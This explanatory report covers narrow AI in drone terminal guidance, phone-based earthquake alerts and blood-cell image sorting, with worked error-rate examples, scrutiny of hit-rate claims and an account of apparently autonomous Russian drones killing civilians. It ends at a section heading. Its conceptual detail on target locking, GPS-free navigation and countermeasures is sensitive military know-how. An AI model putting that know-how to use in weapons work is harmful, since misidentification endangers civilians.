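# Narrow AI in weapons guidance, disaster warning and medical image reading

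## What do these uses of AI have in common?

Narrow AI is software that engineers build or train for one bounded task, such as following a vehicle in video or sorting white blood cells. Armed forces, warning services and medical laboratories all use it for jobs in which an error can kill someone. Armed forces use it for terminal guidance, which is steering a munition through the last part of its flight. Warning services use it to detect earthquakes and forecast storms and floods, and medical laboratories use it to sort images of cells.

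Hunder (2025), in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, reported a 20-kilometre drone strike on what appeared to be a Russian tank. The Ukrainian pilot, call sign Mex, said he could not have hit it without the targeting software on board. In April 2025, Google's Android Earthquake Alerts, which relies on the motion sensors in ordinary phones, detected a magnitude 6.2 earthquake under the Sea of Marmara in Türkiye 5.31 seconds after it began and alerted more than 16 million users. Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues (2026), a team at Google, reported these figures in *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts*. EasyCell, a laboratory device, uses neural networks to give each blood cell in an image a provisional label, and a qualified technologist works from those labels, according to the regulatory summary in Innolitics' *EASYCELL CELL LOCATOR*.

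### Narrow AI in safety-critical use

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines narrow AI as a model or system for one specific task, such as playing chess, or a few very similar ones. It contrasts narrow AI with general-purpose AI, the kind behind chatbots. Most current debate about AI safety concerns general-purpose AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which grew out of a meeting of more than 100 participants, excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

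Narrow systems fall under an older discipline, safety engineering. Knight, in *Safety Critical Systems*, defines such systems as those whose failure could cause loss of life, significant property damage or damage to the environment, and he lists medical devices and weapons among the well-known examples. The definition in *Safety Critical*, from the engineers' professional body IEEE, adds serious injury and the word "directly". For guidance, warning and diagnosis, the relevant harms are death and serious injury, and a missing output can cause them just as a wrong one can. Weapons fit the definition a little awkwardly, since they also kill when they work as intended. For them, the safety question is whether they hit the wrong people or fail the soldiers relying on them.

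### From sensor to action

All three sectors use roughly the same process. A sensor turns something in the world into numbers, and a model turns those numbers into a score, such as how strongly a patch of video resembles a truck. A score above a threshold chosen by a person leads to an action. There is also a person somewhere in the process who may or may not be able to intervene. The sensors vary widely. The *AI Solutions Catalogue for Early Warning Systems*, from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, includes a wildfire network of solar-powered gas detectors with built-in AI.

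*Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) describes how a stationary phone's accelerometer, the sensor used to rotate the screen, picks up an earthquake's first, faster wave. The phone sends a signal and its rough location to a server. The server combines signals from many phones to confirm that an earthquake is under way, estimates its location and magnitude, and uses these to predict how strongly each area will shake. Expected light shaking triggers a "Be Aware" notice, while stronger shaking triggers a full-screen "Take Action" alert with a loud sound. In the Marmara earthquake, the first alert went out 0.43 seconds after detection, too soon for anyone to have reviewed it, so the only people involved were the phone users.

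A drone's sensor is usually a camera. Target recognition involves detecting an object, classifying it and tracking it as it moves, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think-tank study based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers. The software then adjusts the motors or control surfaces to keep the drone pointed at the object. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman explains in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that such software compares camera images with stored examples and does not understand the situation as an operator does.

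A person normally chooses the target before the software takes over. In HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, former drone operator Dmytro Zhluktenko describes a pilot who picks and marks the target, after which the drone can finish the flight even if jamming cuts the link. Once the link is gone, the pilot cannot call the drone back. One add-on module, the TFL-1, guides the drone over the final 400 to 500 metres, according to UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. CSIS describes another kit, ZIR, that can work alone for up to 3 kilometres, or a little under two minutes at the same speed.

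In at least one account, a weapon chose its target without a person. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reported that Ukrainian investigators had found a small Nvidia computer and readable object-recognition code in the drone's wreckage. If the drone did choose, it was an autonomous weapon system, meaning one that selects and attacks targets without further human action after it is activated. The code shows that the drone could identify objects, but it doesn't by itself show whether a person or the drone chose this target.

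The blood-cell chain gives a person much more room to intervene. It starts from a peripheral blood smear, a thin stained film of blood on a glass slide. A camera captures the cells, the network scores each image against the possible cell types, and the label with the best score becomes the pre-classification, which the technologist confirms or changes. The US rule, which FindLaw's *Automated cell-locating device* gives as current in January 2025, describes a device that locates cells so that the operator can identify and classify each one. Although the rule leaves classification to the operator, in practice the person often starts from the machine's answer, and people tend to accept such answers even when other evidence contradicts them, which is known as automation bias.

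### Learned models and hand-written rules

A siren that sounds when a river gauge passes four metres follows a hand-written rule. Someone chose the four metres, and anyone can read, dispute and change the rule. Hand-written rules don't work for recognising a tank half hidden behind trees, because nobody can describe in advance the pixels of every such picture.

Developers collect labeled examples. For a model that reads cell images, experts record what each of thousands of images shows. The model is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. In a neural network, the weights set the strength of the connections between layers of simple units. Before training, the model's scores for the possible labels are useless. For each image, the training program computes a penalty by comparing the model's scores with the expert's label, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction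 that reduces the penalty. A common penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the score for the correct label. If the image shows a monocyte (a type of white blood cell) and the model scores "monocyte" at 0.2, the penalty is −ln 0.2, about 1.61. If further training raises the score to 0.9, the penalty falls to about 0.11. After many passes through the examples, the developers stop adjusting the weights and test the model on images they held back from training.

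Nobody wrote the rule the model learned, so nobody can check it by reading it, and safety checks have to rely mostly on testing. The model can also only reflect its training examples and their labels. CSIS lists infantry, tanks, minivans and civilian automobiles among the classes that ZIR's model can identify, but a correct label of "minivan" gives no information about who is inside. Performance can also drop when the data a model is used on differ from its training data, which researchers call distribution shift.

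Many deployed systems combine learned parts with hand-written ones, and the label "AI" doesn't show how much of each a product contains. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes machine vision that stores an image of a target and locks onto it as it moves. This can work without identifying the target. Mex described a system that tracks the target and also has a memory bank trained on motorcycles, cars and so on, which helps it adjust towards a vehicle during the approach. The TFL-1 has separate modes for manual tracking, for AI targeting and for a neural network tuned to armoured vehicles. Google's earthquake system estimates magnitude from phone data, then uses shaking relations from ShakeAlert, the US warning system, to draw the area for its stronger alert. The difference matters after a failure because an engineer can correct a faulty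 formula directly, whereas a faulty learned model usually needs new examples and more training.

### Counting the errors

Three measures describe how often such a system is right. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system detects. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value, which some engineers call precision, is the share of its alarms that are right. It depends on the other two and on prevalence, the share of all cases that are real:

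Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose a hypothetical test has 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity for a disease that one person in 1,000 has. Among 100,000 people, 100 have the disease, and the test detects 95 of them. The other 99,900 are healthy, but the test wrongly flags 1% of them, or 999 people. Of the 1,094 alarms, only 95, about 8.7%, are right. The test is not a bad one, but there are so many healthy people that even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than correct ones. In a group where one person in ten has the disease, about 91% of the same test's alarms would be right.

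So a predictive value means little without knowing the population it was calculated from. Mousavi and colleagues report a precision of 99% for the Marmara alerts, with 90% of the people in the shaken region in areas that could receive a correct and timely alert. They calculated this within one real earthquake, by comparing the areas that got alerts with the areas that shook. It is a good measure of how well the alerts matched the shaking, but it doesn't measure how often phones sound an alarm when there is no earthquake. Someone deciding whether to trust the next alert would need both.

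### Moving the threshold

Sensitivity and specificity are not fixed properties of a model. They change with the threshold. A lower one catches more real cases and raises more false alerts, and a higher one does the opposite. Here is the same hypothetical population of 100,000, with made-up but plausible values for three settings of one model:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Real cases missed, of 100 | False alerts | Alarms that are right |
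|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 95% | 1 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| Middle | 95% | 99% | 5 | 999 | 8.7% |
| High | 80% | 99.9% | 20 | about 100 | 44% |

The best row depends on how bad each error is. If the score is a true probability p, a false alert does harm F and a miss does harm M, then the expected harm is (1 − p) × F from acting and p × M from not acting. Acting does less expected harm when p is above F ÷ (F + M). Someone who thinks a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alert should therefore act when the probability is above 1%. The formula rarely settles where to set the threshold, because real scores are often poor estimates of probability and people disagree about how to value a life. But it shows that anyone who sets a threshold is making a judgement about harm.

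The two Android alert levels show how much the choice of threshold can matter. At the "Be Aware" level, the system missed 9% of the people who felt the Marmara earthquake. At the stricter "Take Action" level, it missed 99% of the roughly 8 million people exposed to moderate shaking, and the remaining 1% could have received the alert only 7 to 18 seconds after that shaking arrived. Most of these people had already received the "Be Aware" alert. The immediate cause was that the system underestimated the magnitude, stopping at 6.04, which made the alert area too small. A lower threshold for "Take Action" would have reached more people, but it would also have triggered loud, screen-filling alerts for weaker shaking in other earthquakes. Stogaitis warns that such false alarms erode public trust.

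The same weakness had worse results in Türkiye's far larger earthquakes of 2023. According to Android Authority's *Google admits Android's earthquake alerts failed ahead of deadly quake* (2025), the system sent 500,000 "Be Aware" notices when it should have sent 10 million "Take Action" alerts. 9to5Google reported that a later simulation of the first 2023 earthquake produced alerts on that scale, though simulating a known disaster is weaker evidence than success during a real earthquake.

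Waiting for more data can reduce both kinds of error, but in earthquake warning it also leaves people less time to take cover. A laboratory technologist who is unsure of a cell has time to look again.

### Where the sectors differ

The table splits disaster warning in two, because an earthquake alert and a storm forecast leave very different amounts of time for human review.

| | Terminal guidance | Earthquake alerts | Storm and flood forecasts | Blood-cell images |
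|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for human review | Seconds; none once the link is lost | Effectively none before the alert | Often days | Minutes to hours |
| Is the truth known later? | Sometimes | Usually, within hours or days | Usually, though local flooding can go unrecorded | Often, if someone rereads the slide or runs further tests |
| Who bears a false alarm? | Civilians or friendly troops whom the weapon strikes by mistake | The public, through disruption, panic and lost trust | Residents who evacuate for nothing | The patient, through worry and needless tests |
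| Who bears a miss? | Soldiers who depended on the strike | People caught by the shaking | People in the path of the storm or flood | The patient, through late treatment |
| Is an opponent trying to deceive the system? | Yes | Not normally | Not normally | Not normally |

The row about later truth determines whether anyone can calculate the measures, since sensitivity requires a count of the cases that the system missed. Earthquakes are frequent and leave records on independent instruments. *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 312 detections a month over three years. The area where people felt an earthquake is less certain. For the Marmara earthquake, Mousavi and colleagues combined maps of shaking with public reports and a Google survey in which 231,710 of 239,779 respondents said they had felt it. The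 survey reached people who were already searching for news of an earthquake, so it helps to locate the shaking but can't give the share of residents who noticed it. Jamming may cut a drone's video while the software is guiding it, and unless something else is watching, there may be no record of what the drone hit.

How far one should trust the choice of threshold also depends on whom the errors harm. A patient having a blood test could suffer from either error, so the laboratory can at least try to balance them in that patient's interest. In terminal guidance, a missed tank harms the army that sets the threshold, but a false match may harm a family in a car.

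Weapons guidance also has to work against an opponent who is trying to defeat it. CSIS found both armies in Ukraine using inflatable tanks, false artillery positions, camouflage and jamming. It reports that recognition software can pick out some decoys that fool the human eye, but it also lists decoys among the main obstacles to recognition and says the models need constant new data as the other side changes its methods. Differences in stains and scanners can also mislead software that reads cell images, but they aren't deliberate attempts to defeat it.

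## How does AI guide a weapon to its target, and how well does it work?

Homing weapons are decades older than the drones now flying over Ukraine. A heat-seeking missile steers towards a hot source, such as the exhaust of a jet engine, while a radar-homing missile steers towards radio waves that bounce off the target. Both work best when the target stands out from its surroundings, like an aircraft against the sky or a ship on open water. A truck on a road is harder to track, because the ground also reflects radar and other trucks give off about the same heat.

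A camera gives the weapon more detail, so software can follow the shape and pattern of one particular object. By the 1970s some missiles could already lock on to a patch of high contrast in a television picture, and later cruise missiles compared the ground beneath them with stored images. Small, cheap computers can now run learned recognition models. CSIS puts the cost of the guidance module from The Fourth Law, the Ukrainian company behind the TFL-1, at about $50 to $100, which is cheap enough for a drone that flies only once.

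### Finding the way without satellites

Jamming often blocks satellite navigation over the battlefield, so some drones work out their position from pictures of the ground. Ukraine's defence ministry described the method in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*. The drone carries high-resolution satellite images of the area. In flight, its software compares the roads, rivers and landforms in the camera picture with those images. The software uses the best match to estimate the drone's position, and the autopilot uses that estimate to correct the course.

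A drone can also estimate its own movement from how the ground shifts from one frame to the next, a method called visual odometry. Small errors add up over a long flight, so matching the ground to the map helps reset the estimate. Both methods need a clear view of ground with distinct features. Skydio, an American maker of reconnaissance drones, told CSIS that its version at first worked only below 30 metres, because there were too few features to follow from higher up. Better software and more data later raised the limit to 300 metres.

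A drone that "uses AI" may use it for only part of its flight. The Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range drone that reportedly made up to 80% of the successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, could fly parts of its route by itself when CSIS studied it, but operators mostly handled the final approach by hand.

### Recognising an object and locking on

Near the target, the software may try to recognise objects in the camera picture. CSIS reports that recognition in combat now works from about 1 kilometre on average, up from 300 metres, and from 2 kilometres in the best conditions. But a Ukrainian manufacturer quoted by the Institute for the Study of War in May 2025 said that the cameras on first-person-view (FPV) drones, small drones that a pilot flies through a live video feed, couldn't recognise targets at 500 metres. Both may be right, since cameras, weather and targets differ, so it is safer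 not to treat any one range as typical.

The Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing drone, locks on to a moving object that contrasts with its background and follows it without classifying it as a tank or a car, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. Such a tracker needs less computing power than one that recognises objects, but it can't detect when the operator has locked on to the wrong vehicle.

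The Fourth Law showed CSIS how a pilot uses its target lock. The pilot flies the drone by video until a truck appears in an enlarged part of the picture, then flips a switch. A red square appears around the truck and the onboard computer takes control. One algorithm follows the truck from frame to frame while another flies the drone towards it. A separate neural network keeps redrawing the truck's outline so the drone doesn't drift towards part of the background.

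An onboard computer can help even where nobody is jamming, because it avoids the radio delay between the drone and its pilot. CSIS puts that delay at two to three seconds. A truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers 33 to 50 metres in that time, so the pilot is always steering at a place the truck has left.

Armies want the technology mainly because of jamming. Russian units often protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cut radio links within about 200 to 300 metres. A pilot can lock onto the target from outside that radius and let the drone finish the attack alone. The same method works when a hill or building blocks the signal as the drone descends.

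The lock does not help a drone that never gets within sight of a target. According to the Institute for the Study of War, the head of one Ukrainian drone maker said in 2024 that Russian forces were placing jammers along the front line, so pilots struggled to keep contact with their drones from launch. Some systems partly solve this problem. The VGI-9, another widely used Ukrainian system, can keep a drone at the same height, speed and direction through a jammed area until the pilot regains contact on the far side.

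A weapon that reaches its target does not always destroy it. Operators told CSIS that they expect a hit within a "reasonable impact radius", which usually means somewhere on the tank or trench but not necessarily on its weakest point.

### Who chooses the target

With most publicly documented weapons, a person picks the target and the drone finishes the attack. The Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics sells software that works this way, its chief operating officer said in *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, a 2024 Reuters story published in The Christian Science Monitor. By then the company had sold more than 15,000 copies to drone manufacturers and delivered over 10,000.

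Russia's Tyuvik, a light attack drone, also relies on an operator to choose the target and then strikes by itself, according to its developers, whose statement was reported by the Institute for the Study of War. They announced serial production in May 2025. Russia uses the standard Molniya far more than its more expensive weapons. CSIS cites about 2,200 launches of one Molniya model in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 of the Lancet, an older munition that costs perhaps ten times as much.

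The Hornet is an American-made loitering munition, meaning one that can circle over an area before it attacks. One unnamed defence source told the defence publisher Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, or about 110 a day, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). The source gave no hit rate. Janes' own reference work describes an optical system for "autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement of targets".

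That description could cover a weapon that selects its own target, and so could the Ukrainian ministry's account of its medium-range drones in Euromaidan Press. An operator flies the drone to a chosen square on the map. The onboard software then takes over, recognises military equipment from patterns it was trained on and marks a valid target for the final dive. Yet Hunder reported that Ukraine has also said a human must make any decision to strike. Perhaps an operator approves the marked object, a step the ministry's account doesn't mention. If not, the two statements are consistent only if sending a drone to a map square counts as deciding to strike whatever the software finds there. International talks on autonomous weapons would also have to settle whether it does, among other questions.

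The V2U, a Russian drone, is the strongest candidate for an autonomous weapon system already in regular use. CSIS judges that it is likely fully autonomous. Ukrainian specialists who took apart V2Us recovered in October and November 2025 found no modem or other means of outside communication, so no operator could have picked a target during the flight. Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president, said in Gwara Media (2026) that a crew can send a drone in some direction with a picture of a warehouse and have it attack the first warehouse it finds. He said that Russia used V2Us against petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026.

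CSIS also describes a May 2025 attack in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS treats this as evidence that the drones selected the target themselves. The evidence is weaker than for the later drones because V2Us recovered in June and July 2025 still carried mobile-network modems, so an operator might have been able to redirect the group.

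### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case, mentioned in the previous section, is a Russian drone strike that killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) explains why Ukrainian investigators think the drone, a Molniya with an experimental guidance system, chose its own target. It had a camera but no antenna for contact with an operator. It flew in a group of about six, none of which sent any radio signal. The investigators said its code listed the kinds of object it had been trained to attack.

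The missing antenna is the strongest of these clues, because a drone without a receiver cannot have taken instructions in flight. The investigators believe the crew programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and the software picked an object there, probably the propane tanks, although someone could have fixed the exact aim point before launch.

All of this is publicly known only from a single investigation by *The New York Times*. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) and the other accounts repeat its reporting, so they don't independently confirm it. The newspaper's reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people doesn't appear in the article.

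According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. So the software didn't mistake these people for soldiers, and it may have recognised the propane tanks correctly. People had also chosen to send an armed drone to a petrol station in a city, where even a perfect hit on a propane tank could have killed bystanders.

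Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told the newspaper that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians while using fully autonomous targeting, though CSIS had already written in its study of Russia that the V2U's use had caused civilian casualties. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said that his country had also tried a fully autonomous system, against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Tom's Hardware adds that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024.

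The table sets out who picks the object in each case, and where the information comes from.

| Weapon or software | Used by | Who picks the object to hit | Basis for the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Fourth Law's module | Ukraine | The pilot, in the version shown | Maker's demonstration to CSIS |
| NORDA Dynamics software | Ukraine | The pilot | Company executive, in The Christian Science Monitor |
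| Tyuvik | Russia | An operator | Developers' statement, relayed by the Institute for the Study of War |
| Molniya, standard version | Russia | An operator | Open sources and interviews, in CSIS |
| Hornet | Ukraine | Unclear | One unnamed source and a reference work, in Rozouvan |
| V2U | Russia | Probably the drone | Recovered drones, in CSIS |
| Molniya, experimental version | Russia | Probably the drone, at a place people chose | Ukrainian investigators, in Meduza |

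### Testing the performance claims

The Fourth Law makes the best-known claim about how much this guidance helps. In July 2025, Tech.eu's *The Fourth Law secures funding for autonomous defencetech robotics* (2025) reported that the company's products raised the success rate of FPV missions by 2 to 5 times. Two months later, the company's chief executive, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told Litnarovych, a reporter at UNITED24 Media, that the figure was 2 to 4 times. An army colonel said in an interview cited by DroneXL (2026) that pilots have flown with the module in combat since March 2025 and that dozens of units use it. But both figures come from the company that sells the module, and Defence Matters noted that nobody had published independent test data.

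How much AI guidance can multiply a drone's hit rate also depends on the starting rate. In July 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that the hit rate of most FPV units had fallen to between 30% and 50%, and that new pilots' rates could be as low as 10%, according to The Christian Science Monitor. A fourfold gain is possible only if the starting rate is 25% or less, so most of these units could not achieve one. A new pilot's rate might well rise from 10% to 40%, though that pilot would still miss more often than not. A skilled pilot who already hits half the time could at most double that rate.

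The same official said that AI-guided drones might reach about 80%. This was a prediction, and it shouldn't count as a test result.

CSIS presents a similar figure as a result already achieved. In the summary of its Ukraine study, it puts the success rate at 10 to 20% without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80% with it, and calls this a three- to fourfold improvement. But those ranges imply an improvement of 3.5 to 8 times. The body of the study gives a different baseline, based on interviews with operators, of 10 to 15% for most missions and 30 to 50% for highly skilled pilots. Compared with the skilled pilots' rate, 70 to 80% would be an improvement of 1.4 to 2.7 times. The study relies on interviews, and in discussing these baselines CSIS says only that last-mile guidance can offer a significant boost.

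CSIS also reports that units now need one or two drones per target, down from eight or nine. This may be the claim about hit rates in another form rather than separate evidence. If 12% of drones hit, a unit needs about eight per hit on average, and if 75% hit, it needs about 1.3.

#### Hits out of what?

Even an accurate hit rate can mislead if the reader doesn't know which drones it includes. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones. Jamming, weather and faults bring down 40 before their pilots can lock on to anything. The other 60 lock on, and 48 of them hit. The guidance software's success rate is 80% of the drones that locked on, but only 48% of the drones launched hit their targets. A manufacturer would naturally quote the first number, while a commander would care more about the second. A difference in which drones were counted might also explain why the official's figure for ordinary units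 is so much higher than the one in CSIS's interviews, though neither source says what it counted.

NORDA Dynamics' chief operating officer admitted that his company couldn't always confirm hits visually, because the most valuable targets sit behind heavy jamming. He was sure of three destroyed tanks and many strikes on supply targets. By then, the company had delivered more than 10,000 copies of its software. These figures don't give a success rate, since many copies may not have flown yet, but the gap between them suggests how little a maker may know about its own product's results.

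Ukraine also runs a points scheme that gives units extra purchasing power for confirmed strikes, as DroneXL explains. Units therefore have much more reason to film and submit their hits than to document drones that disappeared. A hit rate calculated from these records would probably be too high unless someone also counted every launch.

Video of a hit doesn't prove whether a person or software was steering. The maker of the Lancet says it has hit fast Ukrainian sea drones. Ukrainian specialists who watched footage of one strike told CSIS that the manoeuvres looked more like a person flying by hand than the Lancet's upgraded guidance.

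A frontline unit testing the TFL-1 hit the chosen target with each of its first 10 drones, according to RBC-Ukraine, which relayed a report in the French newspaper *Le Monde*. Ten launches are too few to establish the hit rate precisely. If the true rate were 74%, a unit would still get ten hits in a row about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). The result does make a true rate of 30% very unlikely under the test's conditions. But there was no matching set of launches without the module, and a first trial may take place in better conditions than ordinary frontline use.

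A fair comparison would randomly assign drones with and without the module to similar missions during the same weeks, and count every launch. Comparing this year's AI drones with last year's manual ones would be misleading because the jamming changes. Max Makarchuk, who leads AI work at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology programme, said in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* that the share of drones hitting their targets was constantly falling. A module could therefore be useful even if the overall hit rate was lower than a year earlier.

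#### Operators' doubts in 2025, and wider use in 2026

Many people who used these systems in 2025 were unimpressed. A drone pilot called Bohdan, whose unit had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and did badly against a vehicle driving over rough ground. Heorhii Volkov, who commands another drone unit, found it most useful when the target was already burning and easy to see. The manufacturer quoted by the Institute for the Study of War also called the technology "raw". He thought it worked normally on longer-range fixed-wing drones but was mediocre on the small quadcopters at the front.

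Part of the trouble was poor products. Viktor Sakharchuk, head of the Ukrainian company Twist Robotics, said a first wave of AI-guided drones came in March 2024 and had largely collapsed by June. He said another company had sold cheap kits without training, the guidance didn't work, and soldiers lost interest. Sakharchuk sells a competing product, so he has a reason to blame the cheap kits. But Euromaidan Press reports more generally that soldiers who had paid for such upgrades stopped buying them after seeing how they performed.

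Soldiers could also use drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot interrupt. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's AI committee, considered this far more effective than AI targeting. Makers of AI targeting compare it with ordinary radio-controlled drones, not cable-controlled ones. However, the cable's weight reduces how far the drone can fly and how much it can carry.

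Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, argues that AI guidance has largely solved the jamming problem. He writes that it spread first to FPV drones in 2025 and then to medium-range drones, which began hitting Russian supply convoys relentlessly in the spring of 2026. Axe is a journalist with no product to sell, but he gives no measured hit rate, and neither do Rozouvan or CSIS's 2026 study of Russia. There seems to be no public independent trial with a stated baseline.

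The scale of use is some evidence that AI guidance works. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, out of nearly 2 million, and in 2026 it reportedly fired 10,000 Hornets in a single summer. Armies that had already abandoned bad versions of this technology probably wouldn't buy so much of it if it were still failing. AI guidance probably helps now, especially at medium range and where jamming is heavy, but the evidence doesn't establish how many times more effective it makes a weapon.

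The type of target may explain much of the disagreement. Lyuba Shipovich, who runs the Ukrainian organisation Dignitas, said in 2025 that AI targeting worked best 40 to 120 kilometres behind the front, against fixed and valuable targets such as radars. Few friendly soldiers are near a radar station that far back. Units generally avoided AI targeting at the front line, where a mistake could hit their own side. The convoys that Axe describes are harder targets because they move, can pass behind trees and share roads with other traffic.

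### How the guidance fails

A lock can slip from one object to another. The target looks different in every frame because it appears larger as the drone approaches and turns as the road bends, so the tracker must allow for some change. If it allows too little, it loses the target when a tree or a puff of smoke gets in the way, but if it allows too much, it may follow a similar-looking object instead. Combat footage from January 2024 seems to show the second error. The Institute for the Study of War reported that a Lancet drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. If people are nearby, the same error could kill them.

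Poor visibility makes every step harder, since the software can't recover detail that the camera never recorded. CSIS lists fog, rain, snow and darkness among the main obstacles, along with dense city streets. Heat-sensing cameras help at night but also have trouble in bad weather. Volkov reported that trees confuse the software in forests and that it can mistake puddles with a metallic shine for vehicles.

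Opponents deliberately add to these difficulties. Ukraine's defence ministry says its systems can tell real equipment from decoys by combining shape, surface texture and heat, but it published no error rates in that account. Such a check might well expose an inflatable tank with no warm engine, although putting a heater inside the tank could make the check less useful. Russian crews have painted vehicles with zebra-like stripes, which experts quoted by Euromaidan Press believe are meant to confuse models trained on ordinary vehicles. In Zaporizhzhia, defenders have propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks for a similar reason, according to Tom's Hardware. It is unknown whether the stripes or the sheets work.

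### Telling civilian vehicles from military ones

Confusing a civilian vehicle with a military one is the most dangerous of these failures, and it can happen often even with software that is right 95% of the time. Take a hypothetical road on which 1 vehicle in 20 is military. The software's sensitivity and specificity are both 95%. Suppose 2,000 vehicles pass:

| | Military | Civilian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
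| Vehicles on the road | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |
| Flagged as military | 95 | 95 | 190 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 1,805 | 1,810 |

Half of the flagged vehicles are civilian because civilian vehicles are so common here, like the healthy people in the earlier disease example. For 95% of its flags to be right, the system could flag no more than 5 of the 1,900 civilian vehicles, a specificity of about 99.7%.

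If the same software were used on a track near the trenches where 19 vehicles in 20 are military, about 99.7% of its flags would be right. A drone's good record at the front is therefore little guide to how it will perform on a main road far behind it. Medium-range drones are now flying to such areas. Ukraine's ministry describes strikes as far as 200 kilometres behind the line, where a larger share of the traffic is likely to be civilian.

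The problem is worse if a drone keeps searching until it finds a target. Suppose a road has only civilian vehicles, each with a 5% chance of being wrongly flagged as military. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag among 20 vehicles is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and a drone that attacks the first flagged vehicle would be attacking a civilian one. In practice the errors wouldn't be independent, because a model that mistakes one kind of van for an army truck will probably make the same mistake with every van of that kind.

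These numbers are invented, and real ones are hard to find. The makers' public claims are about hits, so a drone that flies precisely into the wrong van still counts as accurate. A pilot who looks at the flagged vehicle before the attack could prevent some errors, because the pilot may have information that the model lacks, such as where the vehicle came from. But both armies also use ordinary cars and vans, and neither the pilot nor the model can tell from shape alone whether one of these is the right target.

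There are very few documented cases of a weapon's software mistaking civilians for a military target. The cases of Volkov's puddles and the Lancet's debris pile involved errors of recognition or tracking, but neither account mentions civilians. The people killed in Zaporizhzhia died because the drone hit a building. In the V2U attack of May 2025, the group of vehicles and civilians apparently attracted the drones, but the public account doesn't establish whether the software misidentified the group or was built to attack such groups.

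In *Когда военных целей нет* ("When there are no military targets"), the Russian outlet Life.ru quotes Yuri Knutov, a Russian military commentator, who alleges that the Hornet's makers loaded images of ambulances, fire engines and school buses so that the drone could attack them when it found nothing military. The article offers no evidence for this. It also mentions a Hornet strike on a car in the Kherson region that wounded a woman and her 19-year-old son. Even if the strike happened as described, it is unclear whether a person or the software chose the car.

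The shortage of known cases is weak evidence that such errors are rare. An attack usually destroys the drone, its video may have cut out before the impact, and the wreckage often lies on territory the other side controls. Neither army gains by publishing its own mistakes. Outsiders can't always examine the software on the drones they do recover, because Ukraine encrypts it to stop Russia from copying it, according to CSIS. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could read the Russian drone's list of targets only because nobody had encrypted it.

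## How are earthquakes detected and alerts sent within seconds?

Nobody can reliably predict an earthquake days ahead, so a warning system has to detect one after it starts and alert people before the strong shaking reaches them. An earthquake's primary waves, or P-waves, travel at about 6 kilometres per second and do little damage, according to ETV Bharat's *How Google Warned Android Users Seconds Before Venezuela's Earthquakes Struck* (2026). Its secondary waves, or S-waves, do most of the damage but travel at only 3 to 4 kilometres per second. Data moves through cables and phone networks far faster than either, so a sensor near the source can trigger an alert before the S-waves reach people farther away.

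The warning time at any place is roughly:

Warning time = (distance from the source ÷ S-wave speed) − time from the start of the earthquake to the alert

Suppose S-waves travel at 3.5 kilometres per second and the alert reaches phones 6 seconds after the earthquake starts. Someone 100 kilometres away gets about 23 seconds of warning, and someone 50 kilometres away gets about 8. Within 21 kilometres, the S-waves arrive before the alert. So the people nearest the source, where shaking is usually worst, get the least warning or none. Each extra second the system spends checking shortens everyone else's warning by a second and adds 3.5 kilometres to the radius of the area without warning.

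### Google's phone network

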